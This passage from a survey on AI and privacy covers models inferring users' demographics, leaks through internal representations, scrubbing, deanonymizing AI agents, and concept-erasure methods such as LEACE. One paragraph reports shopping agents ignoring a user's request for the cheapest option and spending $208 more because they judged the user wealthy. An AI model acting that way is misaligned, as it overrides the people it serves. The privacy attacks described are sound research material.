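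*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested whether models infer demographic attributes from stereotypical cues in artificial conversations, examining both the models' internal representations and their answers to questions about the user. The models did infer these attributes, and for several groups the inference persisted even after the user had explicitly identified with a different group. Using a linear probe to steer the model towards the stated identity largely corrected this.

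These errors are most likely to affect people who do not fit the pattern, such as a male nurse whom a chatbot takes for a woman. The chatbot can make this mistake when his gender is withheld, and might still make it when told he is a man.

### Real conversations

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* that the attributes of real users are harder to infer than those of artificial ones. They used PRISM, the collection on which Choi and colleagues tested their decoder. It contains 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, who reported their gender, age, religion and other attributes. The researchers gave each conversation to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, and asked it to choose a category for each attribute.

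The table gives Kimi's scores out of 100, which here work like the percentage of correct answers, alongside the score for always choosing the most common category.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Most common category |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
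| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat this baseline only for English proficiency and gender. It chose common categories such as "male" and "native speaker" too often, and for ethnicity it did worse than guessing without reading the conversation.

A model may encode more than its answers show, so the researchers also trained linear probes on Llama and on Gemma, a Google model. In some of the later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and always choosing the most common category for nearly every attribute. Their scores were low, at best about 40 out of 100 when distinguishing all the groups. They reached about 70 with only two groups of equal size, where guessing would score about 50. Chen and colleagues' probes had been right at least 94% of the time on conversations that language models wrote.

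Chatbots may infer more about their users than these low scores suggest. Neplenbroek and colleagues gave the models one conversation per test, and switched off Kimi's extended reasoning to save computing costs. The organisers had recruited the participants through data-labelling platforms and often told them to discuss controversial subjects or their values. People who consult a chatbot about their own lives probably reveal more, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can combine clues. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024, and that since 2025 it has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations.

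### Representations that leave the machine

Some systems send a model's internal representations to another machine. A phone might run the first layers of a network on a photograph and send a server only the resulting representation, not the photograph itself. Song and Shmatikov's second network is an attack on this arrangement. Anyone who can run the first layers on their own labelled examples can train the second network, then apply it to the representations the phone sends.

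Some services let a third party run a language model without seeing the user's prompt, by sending that party the model's internal numbers in a scrambled order. *Hidden No More* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs the prompt almost perfectly from these numbers. The third party could then read any diagnosis mentioned in the prompt, whether or not the model had inferred anything about the user.

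Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied a less obvious leak in hospitals. A language model that summarises patients' notes may also produce a list of numbers for each note, which the hospital stores for searching or monitoring. Staff who aren't allowed to read the notes may still have access to these numbers. The researchers gave notes without the structured race field to a version of Llama trained to write hospital summaries, then tested whether probes could recover the patient's recorded race from the numbers.

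The researchers trained the probes on 20,000 notes and tested them on 2,500, with equal numbers from five groups, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. A linear probe identified the correct group 23% of the time from the model's activations at the last word of the prompt. When the researchers averaged the activations over the whole prompt, as search systems often do, the probe was right about 32% of the time.

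They then trained the model to hide race from the probe in the last word's numbers. The probe's accuracy on those numbers fell to 20.3%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and the summaries remained about as good. But the probe was still about 32% accurate on the averaged numbers. A hospital that tested only the last word's numbers and stored the averaged ones would be wrongly confident that its system hid race.

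The model probably did not form race as an attribute in any strong sense. The notes contain many cues to race, spread over hundreds of words, and averaging may collect them. A separate classifier that read only the model's finished summaries identified race correctly 29.9% of the time, and one that read summaries written by doctors did so 29.8% of the time. Much of the information was therefore available in ordinary clinical writing.

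As in the census attack, the leak matters mainly for people outside the majority. Of all the notes Liu and colleagues used, 72% were about White patients, so always guessing "White" would usually be right.

### When the attribute changes the output

Retraining a model's last layer to predict an attribute is a form of probing, so it cannot show that the model relies on that attribute. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, illustrate this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network uses two features to sort the shapes into blue and orange. The same features, weighted differently, might also separate crosses from circles. A new last layer would then recognise shapes perfectly, although shape had no influence on how the original layer sorted colours. Similarly, a disease model could encode race without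 using it to predict disease.

Unequal error rates do not show whether a model has inferred race either. Glocker and colleagues examined models that decide whether a chest x-ray shows no disease, using two large collections from different hospitals. They set the threshold so that the models wrongly cleared 20% of all patients whose x-rays did show disease. For Black patients, the rate was 23% in one collection and 25% in the other, which could mean that the models recognised race and treated these patients differently.

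But Black patients in these collections were younger on average and more often healthy. The researchers drew new test sets in which the racial groups had matching sizes, ages and rates of disease, and the figures fell to 20% and 21%. Models trained on one collection and tested on the other showed much the same gaps as before, which also suggests that the gaps came from the mix of patients in the test. But a gap remained for fluid around the lungs. In the first collection, the model caught 71% of cases among Black patients and 77% among White patients before matching, and 72% and 78% after. Race or some other difference that the matching did not cover might explain this gap.

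The MRI researchers considered race a likely cause of unequal accuracy in models that outline the heart, because the models' representations encoded race. Glocker and colleagues' argument also applies here.

Steering experiments are better evidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked language models to guess which country a user's parents came from, and shifted the models' internal numbers along the direction for race. The answers moved from Nigeria towards France, and reversing the shift moved them the other way. This shows that the models use the direction when someone asks about origin, though they might not use it when someone asks for tax advice.

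They also tested career advice from GPT-5, whose internal numbers are not public. GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when its stored memory of the user listed sports associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male job of a pair in 83% of cases, and less often when the memory listed sports associated with women. This could be because GPT-5 inferred the user's gender, or because it directly associates certain sports with certain jobs.

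Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using real conversations. They added questions about salary, benefits, medical symptoms, law and politics to the end of each conversation, 50 on each subject, and compared the answers of three open-weight models. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

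The topics people had discussed explained much more of this variation than who they were. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, while those about job hunting or tight budgets led to lower ones. The table shows the average difference between Gemma's salary recommendations to two users.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
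| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added about $170 to $190 to the difference, while changing the group added at most $25.

Topics are proxies because groups differ in what they discuss. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. People in Europe and the Americas talk more about pets, and the models more often told pet lovers to see a doctor about the same symptoms. When the researchers added topics to their statistical analysis, the influence of demographic attributes fell by about 15%, so topics explain some, but not most, of the difference between groups.

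A group can therefore receive different advice even if the model never infers who belongs to it. Erasing age from the model's representations might then leave the lower salary recommendations in place, because the model would still respond to mentions of job hunting. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried telling the models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user, but this worked only for the political questions.

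## Whether removing names and personal text protects people from language models

Free text has no separate column for HIV status that can be deleted. To keep a fact about someone out of a language model, an organisation has to find the words that reveal it, both in the training documents and in what people later type into the model. Most tools for this look for identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and addresses.

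### Facts that no training document states

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave enough evidence across other documents to infer it. In inductive out-of-context reasoning, a model infers such a fact during training and can later state it without any of those documents in its prompt.

In 2024, Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements that each gave the distance between a familiar city and a city identified only by a code number. For example, the statements might put the coded city 344 km from London, 878 km from Berlin and 1,053 km from Madrid. Each distance alone fits a circle of places, but only Paris lies on all three circles. After this training, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without first writing out any reasoning. A filter that deleted every mention of Paris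 would have let all the statements through.

In similar experiments, models shown only the results of individual coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased, and models shown only pairs of inputs and outputs could describe the function connecting them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. That is little reassurance now, because current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

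The same thing could happen to a patient. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a language model on its letters and replaces Ruth's name with "Patient 50337" throughout. One letter confirms an appointment in the infectious-disease department, another arranges a blood test every six months, and a third warns against taking antacids with her tablets. None of them mentions HIV, but a model trained on medical textbooks could infer it from the three together. The code makes this possible by marking the letters as being about one person. If the clinic instead replaced every patient's name with the word "patient", the model would have to link the letters through other details.

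Learning about patients is still very different from learning about cities. Treutlein and colleagues built training sets around a single hidden fact, whereas most people appear in only a few documents. The models also already knew a great deal about Paris. Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that, in many of these experiments, fine-tuning had added roughly the same shift to the model's internal numbers whatever the input, which pushed the model towards a concept it already had. A model already has a concept of HIV but not of Ruth, which suggests that it would more easily learn that Patient 50337 has HIV than who Patient 50337 is.

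### What scrubbing achieves

Scrubbing means deleting identifiers from training text or replacing them with placeholders. Where it works, it prevents the model from reciting them.

Scrubbing tools miss some identifiers, however, and deleting more text makes the rest less useful for training. Nils Lukas and colleagues concluded in 2023 that scrubbing reduces leaks of personal identifiers from language models but does not prevent them. They also tested differentially private training that protected each sentence, and the models still leaked about 3% of the identifiers. Protection for a single sentence weakens when the same name appears in many sentences, as protection for a single patient does when relatives' records contain the same private information.

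Removing every name from a text still leaves descriptions that can identify people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population, and a study in which four points in space and time identified 95% of mobile phone users. A letter that says where someone works, when they moved to the area and how many children they have may be just as revealing, and a tool that searches only for names would leave all of it in.

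Scrubbing also leaves the model's general knowledge intact, such as which medicines treat HIV, and the model could apply that knowledge to Ruth's prescription if someone pasted it in.

### Inferring facts from ordinary text

In 2023, Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues gave several language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and had the models infer attributes such as location, age, income and occupation. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a user complains about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work, which suggests Melbourne because this right turn from the left-hand lane is typical of the city. The models could still infer personal attributes after a commercial tool removed identifiers from the comments.

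The 85% figure applies to attributes that people could also infer. The researchers took the correct answers from human readers who studied the profiles, and they tested the models on attributes of which those readers were fairly sure. The result shows that a model can infer what a human reader could, quickly and cheaply, but not that it can infer 85% of what a random user would prefer to hide. In the PRISM conversations, whose participants reported their own attributes, Kimi often did worse than it would have by always choosing the most common category.

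For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built Priva-See, an app that asks for the permissions social media apps commonly request. It passed each user's contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos to two open-weight Llama models. The models made five claims about each of 465 American users, who rated the claims about themselves.

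Users rated 49% of the claims accurate, 17% somewhat accurate, 13% somewhat inaccurate and 18% extremely inaccurate. About one claim in nine concerned medical conditions or mental health. The models generated a correct claim that one participant had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took a particular medicine for it. About a quarter of the claims were about "you or someone close to you", so the app also exposed relatives and friends who had never installed it.

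Radway and colleagues compare these results with an earlier finding that large data brokers were right 24% of the time about people's gender and age band. The comparison is loose because the brokers had to answer a fixed question, while Priva-See could choose which five claims to make about each person. Some of its claims would fit many people, such as that the user owns a suburban home and has a moderate to high income. Others needed no inference because the models had copied a detail, such as an insurance policy number, from the user's data. The researchers could have measured how much the phone data added by showing participants some claims written about someone else and counting how many they accepted.

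Many of the mistakes came from relying on proxies. Wrong assumptions about income were a third of the errors. The models sometimes judged people's income by their neighbourhood, and participants were poorer than average, with 29% earning under $25,000 a year. In another 12% of the errors, the inference was true of someone other than the user. For example, the models concluded from a photo of someone beside a horse that the user rode, but the rider was the user's daughter.

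The study probably understates what a company could do, because the researchers allowed about three minutes of computing per person and the two models were already old when the study appeared.

### Inferring facts from the adverts people see

People can reveal information without writing anything. In 2022 Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by political beliefs, health causes, sexual orientation or religious practices. This was a kind of input restriction, but the system that decides who sees each advert still optimises for engagement, so different groups continue to see different adverts.

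Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used about 435,000 adverts that 891 Australian volunteers had seen on Facebook. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred six attributes of each volunteer from the adverts alone. The researchers compared its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer in Australia, according to the census and an election study. The last column below, calculated from the volunteers' own answers, shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer among the volunteers.

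| Attribute | Gemini | Most common answer in Australia | Most common answer among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 36% | 64% |
| Age (7 bands) | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Education | 45% | 22% | 42% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Party preference | 40% | 3% | 37% |
| Income (12 bands) | 9% | 9% | 16% |

Most of Gemini's apparent advantage disappears in the last column. The volunteers were unlike the population, with nearly four-fifths holding a degree. Only 3% preferred the Liberal–National Coalition, the party that the national baseline assigned to everyone, so that baseline was easy to beat on party preference. The adverts clearly revealed age, where Gemini's estimates were on average less than one band off, and they revealed something about gender. For education and party preference, Gemini beat a constant answer by only about three percentage points, although it identified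 some members of smaller groups, which a constant answer cannot do. For income, it did worse than a constant answer.

Six human readers and several models judged 100 short browsing sessions. The readers were right about gender 74% of the time and the best model, GPT-5, 76%, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size. The difference in cost was clearer, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did the analysis for less than a two-hundredth of the cost of human readers.

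### Withholding the profile but sending the question

*Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi, 2026) describes a system that personalises a chatbot's answers while keeping the user's profile on their own device. A large model on the company's servers drafts a few words of the answer from the question alone. A small model on the user's device, which can read the profile, accepts the draft up to the first word that does not suit the user, replaces that word and sends the text back for the large model to continue. If a replacement contains an identifier, the server receives a placeholder instead.

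The answers scored 90% to 96% as high as those of a large model that received the whole profile. In tests of inferring the user's attributes or linking questions to a person, the system leaked only 1.5% to 3.5% more than sending the question alone.

That baseline is not zero, however. Someone who asks whether an HIV medicine is safe during pregnancy has revealed a good deal through the question alone. Keeping the profile private hides its contents from the company, but the question still contains clues, and the replaced words add a few more.

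Withholding a single field protects people even less when the rest of the profile stays available. *Et Tu, Brute?*, a 2026 study of AI agents that act for users, for example by booking or buying things, found that the agents could infer a user's wealth from one email. The study also reports that when explicit features such as income were removed, the agents inferred wealth from correlated ones. When users asked for the cheapest option, the agents chose one that cost $208 more, reasoning that the user could afford it. In terms of the clinic's three questions, the withheld fact was recoverable and the agents used it.

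### Rewriting text to defeat inference

If identifiers are not the main problem, a user could rewrite the clues too. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on Reddit-style text whose writers had known attributes, testing how well a language model could still infer those attributes. The table shows the model's accuracy on one of the paper's two collections.

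| Attribute | Original text | Identifiers masked | Rewritten against an attacker | Rewritten by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 59% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Place of birth | 55% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Occupation | 57% | 35% | 23% | 20% |
| Marital status | 76% | 49% | 45% | 34% |
| Age | 50% | 38% | 33% | 40% |
| Education | 77% | 64% | 52% | 54% |
| Gender | 89% | 79% | 75% | 73% |
| Income | 74% | 76% | 68% | 75% |
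| Overall | 65% | 41% | 37% | 35% |

The second column shows results for a commercial Microsoft tool that masks identifiers. It nearly eliminated correct guesses about location, because people usually reveal where they live by naming a place. It did not reduce correct guesses about income, which the model infers from remarks about holidays, rent or work that contain no identifier. Masking also made the text hard to read, lowering its readability score from 1 to 0.37. Paraphrasing the text hardly helped, leaving accuracy at 61%, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning and with it the clues.

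The method in the third column has a language model attack the text and uses its successful guesses to guide the next round of rewriting. Shen and colleagues' own method, in the last column, infers the writer's purpose, then keeps the details that serve it and removes or blurs others. Someone asking for advice on a first mortgage at 45 needs to mention their age, but not the hook turn. On the second collection, Shen and colleagues' method left more risk than the attacker-guided one (41% against 33%) but preserved the text better.

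Roughly half of the original risk therefore remained after the best rewriting, though some of it may not come from the text. Gender has two common values, so an attacker who ignored the text might guess it correctly about half the time. Shen and colleagues give no guessing baseline for the other attributes. Location and place of birth have many possible values and are hard to guess, so the large drops in risk for those attributes are the most convincing results.

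Another defence targets the attacker's model instead of the clues. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote each post and ended it with a short string of characters that makes a model refuse to guess. On open-weight models, accuracy fell from about 50% to under 5%. Finding such a string requires the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, so on closed models the researchers could use only the rewriting.

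The clues that survive rewriting are still in the post, so the fall to under 5% does not mean that 95% of the information has gone. An attacker who deleted the string, or used a model that ignored it, could still read them. People who cannot rely on every attacker using a susceptible model should judge this defence by its rewriting alone.

### Models that can search

All these restrictions depend on a model having only its weights and the text it is given. A model that can search the web can also use the pages it retrieves, and removing personal text from the training data doesn't change what those pages contain. If Ruth's name appears on the website of an HIV support group, a model trained on no documents about her can still find the page when someone asks about her.

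Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an AI agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online, and tested it on volunteers. Three professional private investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers, on subjects such as their families, relationships and homes, according to a Russian news report on the study, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026).

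| | Average cost per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | about 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent thus matched the investigators at about one eighteenth of the cost, and it answered 15 questions that none of them could. The investigators could use paid databases and AI tools, but they could not interview anyone or visit places as they normally would, and seven people is a small sample. The result shows that the agent is better value for online research, but it does not show that the agent can replace an investigator. A weak baseline is less of a concern here than in the studies of adverts and phones, because knowing the national average does not help anyone guess a home address.

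The researchers also produced full dossiers on about 140 volunteers for around $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs and completed a questionnaire rated accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average and estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to do the same work. About 80% found at least one fact that they thought would be very hard to discover. One dossier revealed an affair. Another contained a home address that the volunteer believed was not online, and a third linked a volunteer to their father, although neither had ever publicly acknowledged the relationship.

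Nearly all the dossiers contained mistakes, and about 97% of the readers found at least one. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that only about 3% of statements were false and another 2% uncertain, but the dossiers averaged 12,800 words. In a document with 200 statements, a 3% error rate means six false ones. The agent mistook a Facebook page for a family's cat for a volunteer's sister, and it wrongly accused another volunteer of exaggerating their achievements. According to 凤凰网's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, 13% of the false statements that were assessed could have caused serious harm. A reader who has confirmed a few accurate details may well believe the rest.

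These results fall outside the dispute over whether statistical inferences disclose anything, because the agent found particular facts about a particular person rather than estimating how likely people like the volunteer were to have affairs. It often did this by combining sources that were harmless separately. Courts have not always accepted the argument that nothing new is disclosed when the sources were already accessible. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2014 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice made Google remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts from its results, although the notice itself was public. US law calls the protection that comes from facts being hard to gather "practical obscurity", and an agent that does 30 hours of work for $100 removes much of it.

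Individuals can do little to restore this protection. One volunteer planted false details online, including an invented girlfriend and a changed birth year. 凤凰网 reports that the agent's dossier included a note that the person seemed to be deliberately obscuring facts. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend about 5% more. This was a single trial, but it suggests that scattered false details are a poor substitute for the calibrated noise that a statistical office can add to its tables.

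Removing the name from a text should still help, because the agent can't begin without a name and something to distinguish the person from others with the same name. Lermen and colleagues tested how much this protects people, using an agent that identified users of the technology forum Hacker News, and participants in interviews conducted by Anthropic's AI interviewer, from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. In separate tests that matched accounts between two databases, the best method found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. Matching is harder in larger databases because more people resemble the target. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* reports the researchers' extrapolation that the attack would still succeed in roughly 35% to 45% of cases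 with a million candidates.

The people in these matching tests may have been easier to find than someone who is trying to hide. To know the correct matches between Hacker News accounts and LinkedIn profiles, the researchers used people who had mentioned one profile in the other. They did not remove anyone's writing habits or choice of subjects, and people who link their own accounts have less reason to disguise either. In another test, they split one Reddit user's history in half and treated the halves as separate accounts, so both came from someone with no second identity to protect.

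## What each restriction can guarantee, and how to test a claim

Every restriction on a model guarantees something, but usually less than the organisation claims. The table compares seven measures. The last three act on how the model learns, its internal numbers, or what people may do with it, rather than on its inputs.

| Measure | What it guarantees | On what assumption | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|---|
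| Leaving out a record | That record did not shape the weights | No copy of it remains elsewhere in the data | Inferring facts about the person from other people's records |
| Deleting a column | The model never received those values | No other field or note states them | Inferring them from proxies |
| Stripping identifiers | The model has no name or number to attach to a row | The list of identifiers is complete | Recognising a person from a combination of facts, and learning every sensitive column that remains |
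| Coarsening | No single table is more detailed than the chosen ranges | Nobody combines it with other tables | Reconstructing records from several tables |
| Differentially private training | One person's record can change the probability of any result only slightly | ε is small, and few other records contain the same secret | Learning relations that many records support, and applying them to anyone |
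| Erasing an attribute from representations | With the best-proven method, no linear classifier beats a constant guess | The data are those used to fit the edit | Recovering the attribute with a non-linear probe |
| Limiting outputs or uses | People who keep to the limits see only the permitted result | The limits hold | Extracting whatever the weights contain, for anyone who gets hold of them |

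Leaving out a record and differentially private training both limit how much the model's weights depend on that record. If the clinic deletes Ruth's rows before training, the weights do not depend on her record, which is what ε = 0 would mean for her alone. Private training gives every patient a weaker version of this protection. Neither measure stops the model from inferring Ruth's HIV status from her department and pharmacy, which is the inference that erasure targets.

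### Erasing an attribute

One way to erase an attribute is adversarial training, in which the clinic's network learns its task while also learning to defeat an opponent trained to predict HIV status from its representation. The opponent's failure doesn't prove that the attribute is gone, since the opponent may have been too weak to find it. An auditor can train a new probe on the finished network, and the probe may succeed where the opponent failed. Song and Shmatikov's censored networks leaked in this way. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also warn that training against an opponent does not guarantee removal.

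LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) has a proven guarantee against linear classifiers. Let z be the model's list of internal numbers for a patient, with average m₁ for patients with HIV and m₀ for everyone else. A linear classifier gives each patient a score w·z + b, so the two groups' average scores are w·m₁ + b and w·m₀ + b. LEACE makes m₁ and m₀ equal, so the average scores are equal whatever weights the classifier uses. Classifiers usually learn by minimising a convex penalty, which never rises when each patient's score is replaced by their group's average. Here that replacement gives every patient the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as any linear classifier. *LEACE* (2023) also proves the converse, that if m₁ and m₀ differ, some linear classifier beats the constant guess.

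LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the numbers as little as possible:

1. It rescales the numbers so that they vary equally and are uncorrelated.
2. It removes the direction in which the two groups' averages differ.
3. It undoes the rescaling.

LEACE needs only one pass, while the older method of erasing one probe's direction after another can take dozens of rounds and damage unrelated information. In the language model BERT, 20 rounds of that method removed 360 dimensions and still left some information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

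In another experiment, the researchers used BERT's representations of short biographies to predict people's professions, then erased gender from the representations. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers trained a new classifier on the edited representations. Preventing linear classifiers from detecting gender therefore did not ensure that a linear classifier would recognise men's and women's professions equally often.

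### Non-linear probes and later layers

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one of the internal numbers in the clinic's model is 2 or −2, equally often, for patients with HIV and 0 for everyone else. The average is 0 in both groups, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from it. A probe that squares the number gets 4 for every patient with HIV and 0 for everyone else, so it is always right.

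With equal numbers in each group, even the simple cut-off "above 1 means HIV" is right for 75% of patients, because it catches half of those with HIV and wrongly flags nobody. LEACE's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers convex penalties and accuracy is not one.

Real representations behave much like this example. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) tested two older linear methods on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Afterward, linear classifiers distinguished stereotypically male words from female ones with only 54% to 55% accuracy, but non-linear classifiers still reached 93% to 94%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrities' faces, erasing one attribute at a time. On new photographs, linear probes reached an average AUC of only 0.54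 to 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

The layers after an edit are also non-linear. If the clinic's auditors erase HIV status from layer 2, layer 3 could square the number in the example and make the status easy to read again. Many networks also have connections that carry the original input past a layer, so a later layer may still receive the original department and pharmacy. In a language model, editing the numbers for one word leaves the clues in the numbers for other words.

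*LEACE* therefore proposes editing every layer in order. The researchers edit the first layer's output, pass it to the second layer, fit a new edit to that layer's output, and so on. When they removed part-of-speech information from the 7B LLaMA language model this way, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69, so the damage came from losing that information. The researchers do not claim that this method would stop a network from learning to store an attribute in a purely non-linear form. They conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear probe without damaging the representation, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the attribute could be present in encrypted form.

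Newer methods still try to remove information that non-linear probes could recover. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that an attribute becomes steadily harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that the best earlier method left probes 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing. Their own method, Obliviator, brought probes down to about the level of guessing. Obliviator repeatedly reduces a statistic called HSIC, which can detect non-linear relations and, with suitable settings, is zero only if two variables are independent. Erasure reduced accuracy on the main task more when the researchers skewed the data to link the attribute and the task more closely.

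Simai and colleagues' proof covers every kind of probe, but only under two strong conditions. The edited numbers must be independent of the attribute in the whole population, and a decoder must be able to rebuild the original exactly from the edited numbers and the attribute. The first condition alone means that no probe can recover the attribute, and the second means that the erasure removed nothing else. The proof does not show that training on a limited sample will meet either condition. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which isn't true of the clinic's department and pharmacy columns.

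### Two recent methods under probes

In *FAIRSPLIT* (October 2026), Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues divide a network's representation into a part used for predictions and a part meant to collect the sensitive attribute. They trained probes on the representations after the network had finished training. The table compares an ordinary network with the part of FairSplit's representation used for predictions. The tasks were predicting income (Adult), age from face photographs (UTKFace) and reoffending (COMPAS).

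| Data and attribute | Guessing | Linear probe, ordinary | Linear probe, FairSplit | Neural probe, ordinary | Neural probe, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: gender | 50% | 71.7% | 60.5% | 79.1% | 78.5% |
| UTKFace: race | 33% | 69.4% | 48.9% | 68.2% | 60.6% |
| COMPAS: gender and age group | 25% | 45.1% | 25.3% | 48.5% | 35.2% |

FairSplit made the attribute much harder to recover with linear probes, and on COMPAS their accuracy fell to chance. On Adult it made almost no difference to the neural probe. An adversarial method in the same comparison did worse, since a linear probe recovered gender from its representation 80.0% of the time, more often than from the ordinary network's representation.

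FairSplit is designed for equal treatment, not secrecy, and the part it sets aside still contains the attribute. In tests on a large image model, probes identified gender from that part 99% of the time. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore advise organisations to protect the model's parameters if they need to keep the attribute private.

FairTFM, from August 2026, is a tabular foundation model that uses adversarial training. It learns from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new table from a few labelled rows. A bank could mark gender as the sensitive column in those rows, and FairTFM is designed to ignore gender and its proxies when it makes predictions for new customers. During training, an opponent learns to predict the marked column, and the training procedure reverses the opponent's correction signal before it reaches the main network.

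Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, used probes to predict gender, race and age from income data for Alabama. From the raw input without the sensitive column, the probes predicted the attribute with an average AUC of 0.783. From an ordinary model's representations, the average was 0.746, although that model had not received the attribute for the people concerned, so withholding the column had kept out very little information about it. At FairTFM's strongest setting, the average was 0.542. The probes used decision trees and could find non-linear patterns, although one caption calls them linear. But each learned from at most about 1,900 people, and an attacker with more data might do better.

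This protection reduced accuracy. Across 120 prediction tasks, FairTFM averaged 72.9% accuracy at a mild setting and 68.8% at the strongest.

### Why independence costs accuracy

If an attribute is related to what the model predicts, no method can make the predictions both perfectly accurate and fully independent of the attribute. Suppose that 6 of the clinic's 20 patients with HIV (30%) and 98 of the other 980 (10%) will miss their next appointment. A perfect model would flag only those 104 people. A model whose predictions are independent of HIV status must flag the same share of both groups. Whatever that share is, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference between 30% and 10%.

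The most accurate way to achieve independence is to flag 10% of each group. The model then flags only two of the patients with HIV, so at least four who will miss their appointment get no phone call. Overall accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.6%, but for patients with HIV it falls to 80%. A clinic that looked only at the average would think independence had barely reduced accuracy.

The loss in performance grows with the difference between the groups. In one of FairSplit's experiments, Shkabrii and colleagues widened that difference from 5 to 45 percentage points, and the loss in average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks cases, rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points.

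LEACE has a related problem. Suppose the clinic's representation contains a score that is 1 for patients who will miss their appointment and 0 for the rest, and a number that reveals HIV status. The average score is 0.3 for patients with HIV and 0.1 for the others. LEACE makes the averages equal by subtracting 0.2 from the scores of patients with HIV and adding a tiny constant to everyone's score.

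| | Will attend | Will miss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without HIV | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| With HIV, before erasure | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| With HIV, after erasure | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

After the edit, a linear probe can no longer predict HIV status from the score. But anyone who knows whether a patient turned up can now determine that status exactly, which was impossible with the original score. He and colleagues proved more generally that if the outcome and the attribute are related, an edited representation that still predicts the outcome linearly cannot hide the attribute from linear probes both overall and among people with the same outcome.

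They tested this on 19,237 chest x-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. In the scenario, a hospital shares representations of x-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Tubes are common in patients with a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone predicts them with an AUC of 0.886.

| AUC | Original | After LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
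|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

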